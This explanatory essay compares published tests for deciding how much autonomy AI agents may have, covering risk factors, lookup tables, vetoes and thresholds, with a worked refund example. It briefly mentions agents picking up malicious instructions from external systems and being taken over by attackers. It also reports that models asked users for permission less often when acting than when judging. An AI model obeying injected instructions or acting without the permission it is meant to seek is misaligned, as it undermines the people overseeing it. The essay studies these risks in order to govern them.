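Engineers wrote most safety standards for equipment whose behaviour they could specify in advance. In 2026 regulators, companies and researchers proposed several tests for AI agents. These tests use many of the same criteria, such as reversibility and the severity of a mistake, but combine them differently. The choice of test matters most for tasks that do well on some criteria and badly on others, such as issuing refunds.

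### Lists of risk factors

IMDA recommends weighing an agent's risks against its benefits before developing it, and notes that a fixed workflow is sometimes the better choice. Version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026, lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood.

| Affects | Factor | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Carrying out financial transactions | Summarising internal meetings |
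| Impact | Sensitive data | Reading customers' personal data | Reading public information |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Sending data to other companies' systems | Using only internal tools |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Changing records, or operating a whole computer | Reading records, or using a few set tools |
| Impact | Reversibility | Emailing outsiders | Scheduling meetings |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Using its own judgement at every step | Following a written procedure |
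| Likelihood | Task complexity | Applying a subtle policy on data sharing | Listing the action points from a meeting |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reading the open web | Reading a trusted internal database |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | A supplier reveals little about how the agent works | The organisation built the agent itself |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents pass work to each other | One agent works through a fixed sequence |

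External systems appear twice on the list because an agent can leak data to them and can also pick up malicious instructions from them. Autonomy is on the list even though it is what the organisation is trying to decide, so the organisation has to assume a level of autonomy, assess the risk, and try a lower level if the risk is too high.

IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, so two companies could give a task the same ratings and still reach different decisions. None of the ten factors covers whether anyone can check the agent's output, although IMDA discusses oversight and testing elsewhere.

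Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Contextuality is the amount and sensitivity of the background information the task needs. A refund agent that needs a customer's whole purchase history exposes more private data than one that sees a single order. Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference. A logo design needs repeated feedback from the person who delegates it, whereas an objective task can have a strict pass mark.

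This list has no scoring rule either. Tomašev and his co-authors argue that the amount of oversight should change with the circumstances. They also point out that monitoring an agent closely enough for high-consequence work may cost more than having a person do the work.

### How one company sorted its IT requests

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, contributed a case study to IMDA's framework about replacing its own system for handling IT requests with an AI agent. Before releasing the agent, Dayos assigned each type of request to a tier by scoring it on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

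| Tier | Share of requests | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between programs | Finds the cause and proposes a repair; an engineer must approve it |
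| 3. High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Software releases, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos supplied these figures itself. They show how many requests fall into each tier, but not how often the agent handles them wrongly. The company also reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees for the old system.

Dayos rates access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential file, removing the access later doesn't undo the leak. Its tiers also cover only cases where severity and reversibility go together, so a wrong $60 refund, which has low severity and limited reversibility, fits none of them. Dayos doesn't explain how it would place such a case, or how the third question affects the result.

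### Lookup tables

A lookup table settles such cases in advance by giving an answer for each combination of ratings. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from the business research centre MIT CISR, offers a simple one based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It rates decisions on ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk. The paper recommends that companies automate decisions that are low on both and have people lead those that are high on both. Companies can automate clear but risky decisions within strict limits, and use AI to generate ideas for ambiguous, low-risk ones.

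Bara's scheme for office teams has four inputs: how well-defined the task is, how feasible it is to check the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has performed on this type of task. Every system starts as "unproven" on a new type of task, however capable it is at other tasks, and can then progress to "emerging", "established" and "mature".

| Structure, verifiability and capability | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Serious consequences |
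|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

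At Tier 1, the AI helps a person do the work. At Tier 2, a person reviews every output before delivery. At Tier 3, people review a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if they have no error records. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people audit it periodically.

The table is easy to use but incomplete. It has no row for seven of the 36 combinations of structure, verifiability and capability. For instance, a team can't look up a highly structured, moderately verifiable task once its AI system is mature.

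Bara's worked example also departs from the table. A hypothetical software team puts an update to its user documentation in Tier 2, rating it as medium verifiability, moderate consequences and emerging capability. No row with those ratings gives Tier 2. The tiers are defaults that a team may depart from, but the example gives no reason for doing so. The documentation then needs significant revision, and the team moves the task down to Tier 1.

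Ghanem's rule for software security uses five properties: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure (whether someone hostile can influence the information the system acts on). Each row of the rule sets the highest level of autonomy an action may have.

| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Full autonomy | Easy to reverse, minor consequences, a good independent check, and little exposure to adversaries | Removing duplicate security alerts |
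| 3. Autonomy within limits, with a human veto | Either easy to reverse or easy to verify, and too urgent for human review; or all but one of the conditions for level 4 | Blocking a suspicious source of traffic for a limited time |
| 2. Approval of each action | Serious consequences or hard to reverse, with enough time for an informed review | Merging generated code that controls logins |
| 1. Advice only | No good check, and either serious consequences or an adversary | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have influenced |

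Some decisions always stay with people. They include changing the system's requirements, widening its limits, replacing its model and disabling a safeguard.

Ghanem sometimes allows more autonomy when a task is urgent. If an attacker is copying a company's files, an approval that takes ten minutes comes too late, so the company has to choose between level 3 and not automating the response.

An action can meet the conditions for two rows. Blocking a source of traffic is urgent and easy to reverse, which permits level 3. But an attacker can fake the evidence, and if the company has no independent check, the last row permits only level 1. Ghanem doesn't state which row takes precedence. Each row sets a maximum, so the cautious reading is to apply the lower one, but that would rule out some of the fast defences the scheme is supposed to allow.

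Ghanem also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low". This makes the rule adaptable, but two organisations can follow it correctly and reach opposite answers.

### Whether the task needs an agent

A task may be safe for an agent without needing one. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that software teams justify an agent in writing before they choose it over a simpler design. A task is a strong candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

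- Nobody can reliably set out the steps in advance.
- The work depends on ordinary language or ambiguous information.
- It involves acting in other systems, beyond producing text.
- The agent or a supervisor can detect poor progress before it does harm.
- The team can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions.
- The team has set a measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity.

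However many criteria a task meets, an agent is unsuitable if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, if nobody can verify the outcome, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if the design uses several agents only because it looks neater.

Arora and colleagues apply the test to two invented examples. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six criteria. Its target is to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent that comments on programmers' code fails four of the six, because the steps are predictable, the material is structured, the agent reads only one source, and the expected gain is small. For this task, they recommend a simpler program that sends the code to a language model and returns its comments.

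The hospital verdict is surprising because discharging patients is high-stakes. The proposal makes sense only if the disqualifying conditions apply to what the agent can do by itself. In this case, only a clinician may sign the discharge orders. Arora and colleagues don't spell out this interpretation, and a team that read the conditions literally would reject their main example.

Their first criterion also differs from Bara's, because a well-defined task gets more autonomy in Bara's table but counts against using an agent here. The two are compatible because predictable steps make a task both safer for an agent and easier to automate without one. In its 2026 playbook, the World Economic Forum similarly suggests asking whether someone can define success without specifying every step. It recommends starting with work where mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse.

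### Weighted scores and vetoes

A weighted score is an obvious way to fill the gap that IMDA leaves, though none of these proposals sets one out. An organisation rates a task on each criterion, multiplies each rating by a weight, and approves the task if the total is high enough.

Suppose the refund shop rates two tasks from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most favourable, and requires an average of 6. The second task is permanently deleting the accounts of customers who ask to leave, including all backups. A fault could destroy the records of thousands of customers who didn't ask.

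| Criterion | Refunds | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 7 | 10 |
| Verifiability | 4 | 9 |
| Observability | 8 | 10 |
| Performance in trials | 7 | 10 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 0 |
| Limited consequences | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.7 |

The shop would approve both tasks, and deletion would get the higher score. Its excellent ratings on the first four criteria make up for the fact that a mistake would be disastrous and permanent.

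Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If the shop doubles the weight of the last two criteria, deletion's score drops to 5.1, but the score for refunds also drops below the pass mark, to 5.75. A zero on one criterion blocks approval regardless of the other ratings only if that criterion has more than 40% of the total weight, and at most two criteria can have that much.

A veto criterion can rule out a task regardless of its other scores. If the shop blocks unsupervised action whenever reversibility is below 2, deletion fails the test and refunds are unaffected. The disqualifying conditions of Arora and colleagues work this way, as do some cells in Bara's table, such as those that forbid AI when errors are serious and verification is poor.

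However, a simple veto can block useful work. Suppose the shop sends each customer a confirmation email from a fixed template. Nobody can unsend an email, so under the reversibility veto a clerk would have to approve all 1,000 emails a day. At 30 seconds each and $25 an hour, the approvals would cost about $208 a day. If 1% of the emails are wrong and each takes $1 of staff time to fix, the veto would save only $10 a day.

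The shop could instead veto only actions that are both irreversible and severe, which would block account deletion but allow the emails. It should also keep the number of vetoes small. If each of six vetoes independently rejects 10% of suitable tasks by mistake, together they will reject about 47% of them.

### A threshold that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb use "delegation envelopes", sets of actions that an organisation authorises in advance, instead of a fixed veto. An action is inside the envelope if the agent has understood the request, relies on permitted evidence, follows an approved method, and has the authority to act. In their travel example, the agent may reserve a fare by itself, must ask if the extra cost is close to the limit, and may not change an international trip without approval.

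Software often can't be certain that all four conditions hold. A second version of the rule therefore lets the agent act only if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(severity),

where the threshold α never falls as severity rises. If each condition is 99% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 96%. That might be enough for changing the format of a document but not for recommending a medical treatment.

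Armesto and Kolb don't specify α. One way to set it is to compare the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking someone. If a mistake costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer is always right, the agent should act alone when its probability *p* of being right satisfies

*p* ≥ 1 − *c* / *L*.

Three minutes of a clerk's time at $25 an hour costs $1.25.

| Cost of a mistake | Probability needed to act without review |
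|---|---|
| $60 | 97.9% |
| $200 | 99.4% |
| $10,000 | 99.99% |

The refund agent's 98% accuracy is just enough for an average $60 refund, but not for a $200 one. Judging accuracy against the size of the refund seems more sensible than treating all refunds alike.

The method depends on a trustworthy probability for each action, which an agent's stated confidence doesn't provide. Testing alone would take about 24,000 cases without an error to show that an agent meets the threshold for a $10,000 mistake. For the most severe actions, the organisation can set α at 100%, which amounts to a veto because the agent can never be completely certain.

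### Three verdicts on the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants the agent to pay refunds instantly and without approval, and applies three of these tests.

| Test | The shop's ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bara | Medium structure and verifiability, moderate consequences, established capability | Tier 2: a clerk reviews each decision before payment |
| Ghanem | Minor consequences, hard to reverse, enough time for review, no independent check on damage, high exposure to dishonest customers | Level 1: the agent advises and a clerk decides |
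| Arora and colleagues | Four of six criteria met, but two disqualifying conditions | No agent |

All three tests reject instant, unsupervised payment, but they disagree about what the shop should do instead.

Bara and Ghanem differ partly because they define verifiability differently. Bara rates it by how feasible a check would be, and the shop could check whether a vase is broken by asking for it back. Ghanem considers whether an independent check exists, and the shop doesn't have one for damage. Bara's table also has no input for adversaries, although some customers will lie to get money. If the shop had an independent check on damage, or if its customers had no reason to lie, Ghanem's rule would permit level 2, which is essentially Bara's answer.

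The test from Arora and colleagues gives a third answer because it starts with whether an agent is necessary. The refund task fails two of the six criteria because the shop can list the steps in advance and nobody can detect a false damage claim before paying. It meets the other four if the shop caps its losses and sets a target for improvement. But the shop can't verify the outcome or reliably get its money back, and either problem alone disqualifies the agent. Instead, a language model could identify the reason for each complaint, ordinary code could calculate the refund, and a clerk could approve it.

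Changing the process can change the verdict, even if the language model is no more accurate. Suppose the shop pays only after its warehouse has scanned the returned item and confirmed the damage, and it holds each payment for four hours so that software can cancel it. The task then arguably meets all of Ghanem's conditions for level 4 except low adversarial exposure, so the agent could pay by itself at level 3.

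### The argument against full autonomy

These tests assume that an organisation can reasonably give an agent a lot of autonomy for some tasks. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems that can create and run new code "beyond predefined constraints" should not be developed at all. The paper's scale of autonomy starts with a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, rises through models that choose tools and agents that carry out several steps, and ends with agents that create and run new code.

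Mitchell and her co-authors argue that people lose more control at each higher level of autonomy, because users give fewer instructions and developers write less of the code. At a lower level, an inaccurate model might choose the wrong tool. In an agent that takes many steps, mistakes build on each other, and in a fully autonomous one, nothing limits how far the result can depart from what people wanted. A hostile outsider could also take over an agent to steal private information and then use it to find more victims. They accept that autonomy brings benefits, such as more help for less effort, but prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

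They reached this conclusion by sorting the benefits and risks described in research and product material, not by measuring how often each kind of agent causes harm. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy needs qualifying, because an unsupervised agent with very little authority is fairly safe. It is also unclear exactly which agents they would forbid. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test environment is at the top of their scale, but it stays within predefined constraints.

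The refund agent wouldn't be fully autonomous in their sense even if it paid customers unsupervised, because it can use only the tools the shop gives it. Their argument is therefore compatible with deciding most cases task by task. It applies more strongly to agents that can write their own tools.

Ghanem argues that bounded autonomy can be the safer choice. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Each task cost about $152 on average. Ghanem thinks organisations should allow bounded autonomy where actions are reversible and an independent check exists, particularly if people would otherwise be approving more actions than they could read properly.

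Refusing automation also has drawbacks. One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company, told MIT CISR that its agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. It concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. The company still insists that an agent never give a customer a wrong price.

At the refund shop, clerks would need 50 hours a day to handle all 1,000 requests, at a cost of $1,250. If they also decided 2% of requests wrongly, the shop would lose another $1,200, the same as with the agent. On these figures, rejecting the agent makes sense only if it is likely to fail in rarer and more expensive ways, or if the protections it needs cost more than the clerks.

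### Whether the tests work, and whether assessors agree

None of these proposals comes with evidence that the tasks it approves go better than the tasks it rejects. Bara leaves field studies to future work, and Ghanem and Armesto and Kolb report no experiments. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two invented examples. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which suggests that companies find it usable but doesn't show that it prevents losses.

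A test also needs to give similar answers when different people apply it. Nobody who proposed these tests reports measuring this, but studies of related judgements suggest that agreement would be moderate.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer science students judge 156 scenarios in which an agent was about to act. For each one, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, about half. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on the choice among all four options. Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667.

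Experts did no better in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), where at least two of 52 AI specialists rated each work task. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.54 on how far current AI could automate the task and 0.51 on how much human involvement it needed.

Some disagreements are small. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers used a five-level scale to rate how much 20 people had delegated to AI. They chose the same level for only half of the people, but were never more than one level apart. The researchers were rating what people had done, which is probably easier than judging what people should do. Even a one-level difference can matter a lot, because in Bara's scheme it can separate reviewing every output from reviewing a sample.

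*The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far agents could take over work in different occupations, reports much higher agreement. A human rating matched the consensus of two AI models on 71% of 300 tasks, with an alpha of 0.88. But the researchers had only one human rating per task and hadn't recorded who gave it, so they couldn't measure whether people agreed with each other. The human ratings were also higher, putting 46% of tasks at level 2 or above, compared with 37% for the models.

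In practice, how much autonomy an agent gets may depend more on the person deciding than on the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of how much autonomy software developers give coding agents. Developers gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%), but the differences between developers were much larger than the differences between activities. Developers may have good reasons to differ, such as better software tests or less critical software, but with a written test of suitability they would at least have to state those reasons.

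Leaving the decision to the agent wouldn't remove the inconsistency. Pochampally gave the same scenarios to ten models. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points, though about half of these paired scenarios also differed in some other way. Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it only judged one, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models scored between 97% and 100% when Pochampally gave them explicit written rules. This is a good reason for an organisation to make the decision itself and write it down.

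Validating a suitability test properly would take more tasks than most organisations have. Suppose that 5% of the tasks a test approves, and 15% of those it rejects, would lead to a serious loss within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 140 tasks in each group. They would also have to let agents attempt the rejected tasks, perhaps in parallel running, where the agents' decisions have no effect. A regulator or trade association could collect that many cases from across its industry.
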